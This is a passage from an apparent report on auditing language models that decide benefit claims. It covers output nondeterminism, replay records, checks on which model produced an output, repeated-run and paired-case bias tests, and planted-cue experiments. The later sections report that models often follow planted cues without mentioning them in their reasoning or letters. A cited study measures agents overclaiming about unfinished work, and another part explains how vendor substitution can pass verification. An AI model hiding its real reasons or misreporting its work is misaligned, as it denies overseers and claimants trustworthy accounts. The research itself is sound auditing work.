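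Once one token differs, much of the text after it usually differs too. When Gond and colleagues compared outputs from a quiet server and a busy one, the first few hundred tokens often matched, but most pairs had almost no matching stretch after the first difference. Many of these differences may affect only the wording, but some change what the system does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to issue a command to other software, and report that two produced a different command when the shape of the batch changed.

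### Changes of model, software and hardware

The same model can also give different outputs on different equipment, because each type of GPU uses different routines and rounds differently. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. A small reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, was affected most. Its accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. Calculating in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, removed that variation.

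A vendor can change its equipment or software without the customer noticing. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide tells customers to watch the "system fingerprint", a code that comes with each response and changes when OpenAI alters its configuration. OpenAI expects this to happen a few times a year, and says outputs will "mostly" be identical if the fingerprint, seed and settings all match. Microsoft's documentation warns that some variation is common even then. Cohere, another vendor, says updates to its models may make an old seed useless. A customer can therefore detect some changes but cannot undo them, which is a problem if an appeal takes a year.

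Vendors also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues recount that a bug in Anthropic's service went undetected for weeks in 2025. The bug prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. An agency would probably notice Thai characters in a benefits letter, but it would be much less likely to notice if the same bug had changed "with good cause" to "without good cause".

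### Making a model repeatable, and the cost

Thinking Machines tested whether removing the effect of the batch is enough to make outputs identical. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens, ending with the physicist's date of birth. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference would not matter to an auditor, but the texts continued to diverge after it.

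The company then replaced the routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This made each request's result independent of how many other requests the server processes with it, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 texts were now identical. The experiment is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, but it used only one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is a poor guide to how much a benefits letter would vary.

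Repeatability made the server slower, because the routines could no longer adapt to each batch. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with ordinary routines and 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones. An improved version took 42 seconds.

Making answers repeatable slows every request on a shared server. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses batch-invariant routines, produced 24–36% fewer tokens per second. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%.

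Researchers developed several alternatives in 2026. Their speed figures use different baselines and equipment, so they do not amount to a ranking.

| Method | How it works | Reported speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues | Writes text at normal speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and discards everything after a mismatch | Within 3% of normal when one request in 11 needs a repeatable answer | Does not cover a change of GPU type |
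| MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues | Recomputes only the tokens whose two highest scores are close | About half the delay that LLM-42 adds, on two models | A third model needed checks on 49.5% of tokens, against 15–19% for the other two |
| CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues | Reads each prompt alone, then fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries | 15–324% more output than batch-invariant routines | Wasteful on a quiet server |
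| ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues | Adds numbers in the same order on every type of GPU | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as an earlier method with the same aim | Covers the layers that do most of the calculation, but not the whole model |
| Vosti, by Qin and colleagues | Uses mathematical proofs to ensure that batching and stored calculations cannot change the scores | 1.36–3.19 times as fast as one batch-invariant mode at writing text | Slower than ordinary serving |
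| BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues | Fixes the dimensions and position of one protected request within the batch | 0.5–0.8% slower than ordinary batching in a common programming framework | Requires a fixed batch size and setup |

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproFuse, the only one of the six whose main aim is to make different types of GPU produce the same results. The layers it covers gave exactly the same results on three generations of Nvidia GPU in every test. This matters for government records because an agency may have replaced its hardware by the time a case reaches court.

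An agency should test a product's "deterministic" label before relying on it. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. On a Llama model, most configurations gave exactly the same scores under all conditions. On a Gemma model, all four configurations failed in every category of test, and even the best gave different scores in 40 of 296 comparisons between batches. A difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but it may change the token when the top scores are close.

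A benefits office could probably tolerate any of these slowdowns, since it can usually wait a few more seconds for a draft. An agency with its own server could also process claims one at a time, which is inefficient but removes the effect of other requests without new software.

### What a record must hold for replay

A repeatable model is only useful for replay if the agency has kept everything that affected the output. The table compares what an agency can record when it runs a model itself and when it rents one through a vendor's interface, sending text and getting text back.

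| Needed for replay | Agency runs the model | Agency rents the model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim file, exactly as the model received it | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieved documents, such as extracts from the rules, with their wording and order | Yes | Only if the agency does the retrieval |
| The full prompt, including automatic additions | Yes | Its own instructions, but not any that the vendor adds |
| The model's weights and exact version | Yes, if it keeps a copy | A version name at most |
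| Temperature, seed and other settings | Yes | The settings it chose, but not how the vendor's software applies them |
| Serving software, number format and batching method | Yes | No, apart from a code that signals some changes |
| Type and number of GPUs | Yes | No |
| The complete output | Yes | The visible text, but not any hidden reasoning |

It is easy to leave out part of the prompt when recording it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the date into the model's instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of outputs differed between GPUs only because the date had changed. An agency that saved its own instructions and the claim, but not the date, could fail to reproduce a decision and wrongly blame the hardware.

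An agency that rents a model from a vendor doesn't have the weights, the vendor's hidden instructions, or the details of the software and hardware. Better record-keeping can't fix this, because the agency never had the information. It could ask for a contract requiring the vendor to preserve the exact setup and rerun cases on request, but it would then depend on the vendor to check its own work. Using a model with public weights avoids much of the problem, since the agency can store a copy.

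Exact repetition may not always be necessary. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting a model's output vary as long as it has no effect until it passes a fixed check. The record holds the starting material, the prompt, the model version and settings, the steps the model took, the result of the check and the output that passed. Two outputs count as equivalent if they agree on everything that later steps use. For the invented claim, two differently worded summaries would be equivalent if both recorded earnings of $3,100 and the same missed payments.

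This would let an auditor trace what happened without rerunning the model. But Mandl and colleagues designed it for software development, where engineers can often test whether a program works. No such test exists for good cause, so an official would have to judge that part of a claim.

### Checking which model produced an output

An auditor may also want to confirm that the model named in the record produced the output. A vendor might save money by substituting a smaller model or by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization). Requiring a replay to match the recorded output exactly would be unfair to an honest vendor whose outputs vary only because of rounding.

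Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, instead measures how far an output departs from what the declared model would have written. The checker needs the weights, the full prompt, the output and the seed. A trusted copy of the model reads the prompt and output together and computes the scores at every position, which is faster than writing the text again. The checker then calculates, for each token:

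difference = (*u*₁ + *T* × *g*₁) − (*u*₂ + *T* × *g*₂)

*u*₁ is the score of the token the trusted copy would have chosen, and *u*₂ is the score of the token in the output. *T* is the temperature, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the random amounts generated from the seed for those two tokens. If the two tokens are the same, the difference is zero.

Suppose the letter contains "without" and the temperature was zero. If the trusted copy scores "with" at 24.625 and "without" at 24.5, the difference is 0.125, which rounding could easily explain. If it scores "without" at 18, the difference is 6.625, and the auditor should suspect a different model, a fault or an altered letter. One token is rarely conclusive, so the checker averages over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on various kinds of equipment.

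In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. The method detected a model with heavily quantized weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of a short letter. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. An auditor would have to combine many letters to find them, and would learn about the vendor's service in general rather than about any particular letter.

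The method is also weakest in close cases, where a claimant most needs it. If the declared model was almost equally likely to write "with" or "without", a letter granting the claim and a letter denying it could both pass, so someone who switched the outcome might go undetected.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive method, in which the vendor sends a compressed "fingerprint" of the model's internal calculations with the output. It needed only two tokens to detect heavy quantization. But the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not who wrote it. A vendor can compute a valid fingerprint for any text, including a letter that a person wrote, by running it through the model.

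Both methods require the weights, so customers cannot use them on models whose weights vendors keep secret. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods, notes that customers of such models can only compare new outputs with their own earlier samples, which it calls detecting drift. An agency could do this by sending the same set of invented claims every week and looking for changes in the results. This would show the agency that something had changed, but not which model had decided a past case.

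Cryptography might eventually let a vendor prove that an output came from a particular model and hidden prompt without revealing either. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to do this, but producing a proof for a very small model took about 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a vendor could replace almost half the tokens in a response and still pass verification. The system is designed to catch vendors that cut costs and explicitly excludes small alterations to the text, but changing one word can reverse a benefits decision. Stricter settings are possible but require more computation.

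### What a successful replay proves

If an auditor replays a decision on a repeatable system and gets the same output, the record is complete enough to reproduce that output, and the saved output belongs with the saved input. If the record lacked a document that had influenced the text, or if someone had later edited the letter, the replayed output would normally differ from the saved one.

The agency can show that the record is also authentic only if it sealed the record when it made the decision. Otherwise, someone with access to the model could alter the claim, run the model again and save the new output, and the false record would replay perfectly. *AEX* (2026) proposes that services attach signed evidence linking each request to its response, which would make such a substitution easier to detect. On an ordinary server, a failed replay proves very little, because rounding alone may have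 caused it.

Replay cannot show that the decision was right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still calculate the wrong thing. Replay also cannot show why the model reached its answer, because it reproduces the stated reasons whether or not they influenced the result.

Replay also cannot show how close the case was, because a repeatable system breaks even an exact tie the same way every time. To find that out, the auditor has to look at the model's probabilities or run it at a higher temperature.

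## Repeated runs and paired cases: how much decisions vary

An auditor can test a model without inspecting its weights or servers, by submitting case files and reading the answers. This works even if the agency rents the model. The auditor can submit the same file many times to see whether the model keeps reaching the same conclusion. The auditor can also submit pairs of files that differ only in something legally irrelevant, such as the claimant's surname or spelling, to see whether the model treats like cases alike.

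### Running one file many times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of 2024 on 500 hard legal questions, each asked 20 times at a temperature of zero. The questions came from US federal appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. Another model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original judgments in training. The tested models then had to say which party should win.

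Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which only runs at a temperature of 1, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any. The model had given the arguments different weight on different runs. An appeal judge who saw only one of those answers could not have known that another run might produce the opposite one.

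These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary casework, because every question had divided a panel of judges. They also varied widely by model. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable in all three models, so an agency cannot rely on tests of someone else's model to find the cases where its own is unstable.

### Results for newer models

*What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) used the same 20-run design on newer models at a temperature of 0.7, with questions about extracts from companies' financing documents. Each of the ten larger models gave varying answers to between 6 and 29 of about 427 questions (1.4% to 6.8%). Two versions of a very small model gave varying answers to 132 and 162.

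The larger models' results look much better than those of 2024, but Alam's questions were much easier. The larger models got about 95% of them right, so few of the questions left much room for doubt. The results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would handle a dispute over good cause.

Alam also found that, averaged over all the models, answers varied 26% of the time when the extract did not state the answer and 8.5% of the time when it did. An unstable answer might therefore be a sign that the file is incomplete, but instability did not clearly fall when Alam gave the models better extracts for ten of the faulty questions.

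Other tests of recent models have also found decisions that are stable on average but unstable in some cases. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports eight times each, deciding whether each report admitted that a piece of work was incomplete, left this out, or made a false statement about it. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false statement or only left something out, which is the kind of distinction benefits officials often have to make.

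*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models regrade answers from the Thai bar exam at a temperature of zero. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

Some agencies need a ranking instead of a yes or no, for example to decide who gets scarce housing first. Two small models that *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested on homelessness cases produced rankings that ranged from nearly unrelated to moderately similar between runs. A ranking can also be inconsistent within one run. If a model compares households two at a time, it may put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on homelessness and emergency-room cases. The Llama model produced the fewest of these cycles, but the Qwen model's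 rankings changed least between runs, so an auditor has to check for both kinds of inconsistency.

### How many runs are enough

A model's flip rate on a file is the share of runs that go against its usual conclusion. If the flip rate is 5%, the chance that 20 runs all give the usual conclusion is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so 20 runs would show both conclusions only 64% of the time. The table shows the chance of seeing both.

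| Flip rate | 3 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 45% | 74% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An auditor needs 299 runs without a flip to rule out a flip rate above 1% with 95% confidence, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is three divided by the flip rate to be ruled out. Twenty runs without a flip rule out only flip rates above about 14%, so the counts from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and from Alam are minimums, since some of the questions that looked stable would have flipped in a longer test.

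The arithmetic is valid only if every run has the same chance of flipping, which may not be true if the auditor does all the runs in one afternoon. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models 30 engineering problems that contained a flaw. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. It is unclear from the data whether the vendor had changed the model or the model had always varied this much. Verdicts can also vary with the hosting service. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran one open model through two services at a temperature of zero, and the verdicts matched in only 217 of 279 cases. An auditor should therefore spread the runs over several weeks and use the same service that decides real claims.

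An average flip rate can also hide differences between cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated comparisons with two small, older models and found that about 14% of verdicts flipped on average. GPT-4o-mini's verdict never flipped on 8 of the 29 questions, but flipped more than 20% of the time on another 8. In a benefits office, most claimants might get the same decision on every run while a few got decisions that were close to random.

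The best way to divide a limited number of runs among claims depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose the model is equally likely to approve or deny one claim in ten, and its decision on each of the others never changes. With 600 runs, the auditor could run 300 claims twice each. About 30 of them would be unstable, and about 15 of those would get two different decisions. If the auditor instead ran two claims 300 times each, there would be an 81% chance that both were stable and the audit missed the problem. But if the worker who quit over unpaid overtime appeals, the auditor needs to run her claim 300 times to see how much the decision on it varies.

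### Pairs of files that differ only in style

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether a person's writing style affects the decision on their complaint. It used complaints that Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks and other financial companies. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, covering combinations of age, education, social class and type of place, and were told to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a correction or money. Two were the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text.

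The main test used 1,000 complaints. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-class people got slightly more generous results, but the share awarded money never differed by more than 0.5 percentage points between groups. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini, and 2.6–3.3% with Jev.

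Both findings can be true because opposite changes cancel out in a group average. Suppose 1,000 claims are each written in a plain and a formal version, and 19 win only in the plain version while 21 win only in the formal one. The success rates of the two styles differ by 0.2 percentage points, even though style decided the result for 40 people. An audit that compared only group averages would miss nearly all of these cases.

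The individual figures are also more serious than they first appear, because most complaints got no money in any style. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of the versions. If 3.8% of pairs differ, a version picked at random from a pair wins while the other loses 1.9% of the time. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 gives 22%, so a complaint that won money in one style had roughly a one in five chance of getting none in another.

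Not all of this disagreement comes from style. When Priest sent GPT-4o-mini identical texts again on a later day, 2.8% of its decisions changed, counting all three possible outcomes. Some rewrites also altered facts. One checking model flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites, and another in 11.7%. Removing the flagged versions barely reduced the disagreement for GPT-4o-mini, from 5.0% to 4.7% in the complaints checked. Changed facts therefore explain little of the disagreement, but random variation between runs may explain a good deal.

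A paired test therefore needs a repeated-run test for comparison. If decisions on identical files differ 3% of the time and decisions on files with different surnames differ 4% of the time, the surname accounts for about one percentage point. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) made this correction when it tested models that judge which of two answers is better. After the correction, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 with GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 with five models from 2026. Changing the emotional tone still changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100 with the newer models, no fewer than in most of the older results. Claimants write in very different tones, so an agency should include tone in its own tests.

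Spelling and informal wording seem to matter less in stronger models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added several kinds of this noise to otherwise unchanged texts. Each kind alone changed about 2% of verdicts in the most robust model, while colloquial wording changed 12% of verdicts in a Llama model.

Detecting a small gap between groups takes far more cases than detecting unstable decisions in individual cases. If decisions differ in 3.8% of pairs and the true gap between two groups is half a percentage point, an auditor who tests one pair per complaint needs about 12,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A small agency might not handle that many comparable complaints in a year.

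A model could also pass every test of irrelevant differences by ignoring the file, for example by denying every claim. The auditor should therefore add pairs that differ in something that ought to matter, such as proof of three missed payments. Priest did so by adding a documented bank error to some complaints and rewriting others so that the customer was at fault. These edits changed the results 49 to 387 times as much as the largest style gap.

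Other models have done worse when the changed facts matter to the decision. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six recent models on 3,780 insurance claims, many of which differed from another claim only in selected facts. When a changed fact should have changed a judgment about eligibility, causation or coverage, models that had judged the original claim correctly got the altered version wrong 29–40% of the time. Some payouts were correct even though the judgments behind them were wrong, so an auditor who compared only the payouts would have missed those errors.

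### When past cases sway the decision

An agency might try to make its decisions more consistent by showing the model similar past cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests under nine public policies, including airline and warranty rules and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. The study used 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each request came with three near-copies as past cases.

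Changing only the recorded outcomes of those past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek denied the request in all six runs when the past cases were labeled "deny", and approved it in all six when they were labeled "approve". Telling the model to rely only on the written criteria reduced the effect to 29 points. Warning it that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points.

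Yao and colleagues found no such pull in the largest Claude and GPT models they tested, but the facts of the past cases still affected them. With the recorded outcomes removed, all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve a request next to past cases that clearly deserved approval than next to cases that clearly deserved denial. Ten minutes of hot water may look like a minor inconvenience beside a rental with no water at all.

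On requests that human annotators had also judged, adding past cases reduced Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with the annotators by about 20 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by about 15, even though the outcomes given for those cases were correct.

Yao and colleagues deliberately used close cases and wrote the requests and past cases with an AI assistant, so the effect on a real caseload may be smaller. An auditor could still easily miss it, because rerunning a saved claim with its saved past cases might never change the answer. The same claim could get a different answer if it were submitted a month later, after the agency had added new decisions to its database. The auditor should repeat a sample of claims with different past cases, and with none.

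### Voting, averaging and referral

Agencies can run a claim several times and take the majority result. This works best for claims the model already decides the same way on nearly every run. If the model denies a claim on 5% of runs, a majority vote of three runs denies it only 0.7% of the time. If it denies the claim on 45% of runs, a vote of three still denies it 42.5% of the time, and even a vote of 101 runs has about a 16% chance of denying it. Voting also hides how close the claim is, as a low temperature does.

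*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that accepting a proof only if all three runs accepted it improved two of the three models tested, but did not raise the third above its best single run. For a benefits agency, choosing between a majority and unanimity is a policy decision, because requiring three approvals to grant a claim would mean denying every claim on which the runs disagreed.

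Voting across different wordings also helped little. When Priest had GPT-4o-mini decide each complaint in three standard styles and take the majority, the share of pairs with different decisions about money fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop that could be chance. Averaging Jev's probabilities over six orderings of the possible answers reduced the share from 3.3% to 3.2%. Averaging smoothed the underlying scores, but a claimant near the cutoff could still fall on either side of it.

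Rewriting every complaint in one neutral style did more to reduce the group gaps, cutting GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-class gap by 87%. But it also reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions clearly more stable.

Using several different models is better in principle because their mistakes might cancel out, but they often make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that shared errors made a panel of nine models worth only about two independent votes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the errors that Jev and a similar system made with the most confidence. Language models repeated more than 85% of these errors, whereas independent mistakes would have matched only about half the time.

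Sending uncertain claims to a person is probably the most useful response to variation. The agency could run every claim five times and refer it to an official unless all five results agree. A claim with a 45% flip rate would then go to an official 93% of the time, and one with a 5% flip rate 23% of the time. This requires five runs per claim plus the officials' time, and the agency can adjust the rule to fit its staffing.

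If the model confidently denies a claim on all five runs, no one will refer it to an official, even if the denial is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that passing uncertain cases to another model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, mainly because the second model was wrong on the same cases. An official might raise accuracy more, because they may make different mistakes and can telephone the employer, but only on the cases they receive.

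Referral could also be unfair if some groups' claims were more likely to look uncertain. Priest found no such pattern when Jev referred the 20% of complaints it was most uncertain about, though the experiment could not rule one out.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are correct. If training or a badly worded instruction makes the model reach the same wrong conclusion 99.9% of the time, 300 runs will probably all agree on it.

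In Alam's data, across all the models, 91.3% of questions got the same answer on all 20 runs, but only 86.0% got the correct answer on all 20, so about 5% got the same wrong answer every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same wrong label in all 12 responses for 4 of 30 items in contracts.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example closer to public benefits. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 called an eligible applicant ineligible in all three runs. GPT-5-mini got the same case right once in three runs, and GPT-5.4 got it right every time. The models handled ordinary rules well but failed on nested exceptions, where one exception modifies another. Such exceptions are common in benefits law. An auditor comparing repeated runs would at least have seen from GPT-5-mini's varying answers that something was wrong, but would have had no such sign from the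 Claude models because their answers never changed.

A model can also repeat a bias reliably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often models that compare two answers repeat their verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, at 0.992 out of 1, but it was also among the models most influenced by which answer came first. Pokharel and colleagues likewise warn that their consistency measures cannot detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent.

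Models that each give consistent answers can still contradict each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked models whether to break a contract if a better deal was available and the other side would be compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Either model would look consistent in a repeated-run test, but an agency that switched from one to the other could reverse its position on a whole class of cases.

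To find stable errors, someone has to know the right answer. An agency can have experienced adjudicators decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's output, and then compare the results. The adjudicators may disagree about an open-textured term such as "good cause", and the agency then has to decide which readings are acceptable before it can count errors.

### Human officials also differ

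Defenders of language models can reply that human officials give different answers too, sometimes more often than models do. In Poland, boards that include physicians and psychologists assess disability. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 18 physicians and 17 psychologists to read ten fictional files and say whether each person needed constant or long-term care, a finding that can lead to benefits. The two groups rated the people's ability to function about the same, but the physicians said yes in 3.67 of the ten files on average and the psychologists in 5.35, so a claimant's chances could depend heavily on who read the file.

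Judges' decisions can also vary with how sympathetic a defendant seems. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters had varied whether the defendant seemed remorseful and whether a past ruling supported the conviction. When the ruling supported it, the judges always upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction, but upheld the sympathetic defendant's only about 40% of the time. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 24 of 25 runs for one defendant and 25 of 25 for the other. The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy, so only comparing the paired cases could reveal its influence. However, the groups of judges were very small, and a judge might think remorse bears on what a defendant intended.

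Other studies also find more disagreement among people than among models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, and the people's answers varied far more. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found the same pattern on legal questions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges reached inconsistent results on a problem about which state's law applied, and sometimes made outright mistakes.

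People sometimes differ less than repeated runs of a model do. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model and human experts list the legal issues in 50 court judgments. On a standard measure of overlap, two human experts' lists matched at 88.1%, while two runs of the same model matched at 78.3%. For the legal sources cited on each issue, the figures were 97.1% and 73.2%. The pairs of claims experts who checked InsClaimBench agreed on about 91% of their judgments. So humans may be more consistent than models at extracting defined information, but less consistent at answering questions that call for a value judgment.

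The studies also differ in what they compare. The human figures mostly compare one person's decisions with another's, while the model figures compare repeated runs of the same model. The closest human equivalent of a repeated run would be one official deciding the same file twice without remembering the first time. Posner and Saran draw a similar distinction between judges, who differ because of their experience and outlook, and GPT-4o, whose answers differ between runs purely by chance.

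This distinction may not matter much to a claimant, because her result depends on luck whether the agency assigns her file to a strict official or the software samples an unlucky token. On that basis, it is fair to compare how often two officials disagree with how often two runs disagree, provided both comparisons use the same files. An agency that found 10% disagreement between officials and 2% between runs would have good reason to say that the model had made outcomes depend less on luck.

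A model that decides more consistently does not necessarily decide better. In the Polish experiment, the psychologists mostly counted communication and social contact among a person's basic needs, while most of the physicians and models counted mainly physical ones such as eating and dressing. The models found a need for care in an average of 3.57 files out of ten, close to the physicians' figure, while all 35 experts together averaged about 4.5. Replacing the experts with a model could reduce disagreement by applying the narrower reading of basic needs to everyone, and about a fifth fewer people would qualify. The gain in consistency would also depend on using a single model, because the results from seven models, run three times each, varied more than those of either group of experts.

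The agency can also respond to human disagreement of this kind by asking the two professions why they differ and issuing guidance on what "basic needs" means. Random variation between a model's runs involves no competing interpretations to settle. But the agency can measure a model's variation far more precisely than an official's, because it can run the model 300 times on one claim and could never do that with an official.

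A harsh official also affects only the claims they handle, and a claimant who appeals will normally get someone else. If the agency uses one model everywhere, a stable error affects every similar claim, and a second run on appeal will repeat it. An agency that wants to justify a model by pointing to human inconsistency should therefore give the same closed files to two officials and to two runs of the model, then compare how often each pair disagrees and how many mistakes it shares.

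## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

An auditor who has run a claim through a model 300 times knows how often the model denies it, but not whether the reasons in the denial letters affected the decisions. The letters alone can't show this, because a model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. Researchers therefore add an influence of their own. When this changes the answer, they know at least one cause and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

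### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how they added cues such as an answer that an authority figure supposedly favored. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them. Later versions of the test mostly follow the same procedure:

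1. The researchers ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to that answer.
4. They count how often the written reasoning mentions the cue.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the relevant cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Explanations that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a reason for an auditor to trust a letter more.

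Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Models switched to the planted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning mentioned the cue in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. It varied greatly with the kind of cue. The last column of the table shows how each cue might appear in a benefits file, which Young did not test.

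| Cue | Reasoning mentioned it | Possible counterpart in a claim file |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | An earlier denial of the same claim |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | A doctor's or supervisor's recommendation |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | A status code such as "likely ineligible" |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | A note on what quality reviewers look for |
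| An answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | Information the agency had no right to use |

The two cues that models mentioned least often, earlier decisions and other people's opinions, are also the most ordinary, and claim files are full of both.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers count. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether each answer depended on the cue. A second method, which searched for keywords first and used other models as judges only for unclear cases, gave 82.6% overall. For one Qwen model, the rate was 68.3% in the main count and 98.9% with the second method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main count and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible changes to the model and different judging. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since Young ran each question only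 once without a cue. But chance probably explains only a minority of them, because a random switch would have had to land on the one planted answer.

### Reasons that never reach the letter

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before the visible answer, and a vendor may hide that reasoning from its customers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. Both texts mentioned the cue in 32.4% of cases. Only the intermediate reasoning mentioned it in 55.4%, and neither text did in 11.8%, so the visible answer left out the cue in about two thirds of cases. GPT-OSS-120B followed a cue 819 times and never mentioned it in the visible answer.

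A keyword search misses paraphrases, and nobody had asked these models to list everything that influenced them. But a decision letter, which corresponds to the visible answer, is supposed to give the grounds for the decision. An agency that keeps only the letters discards much of the evidence about what influenced its decisions.

A claims model also receives most of its information in a form that makes omissions more likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's preference. These signs came either in the user's message or through a software tool, as a retrieved document would. Some were plain summaries, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

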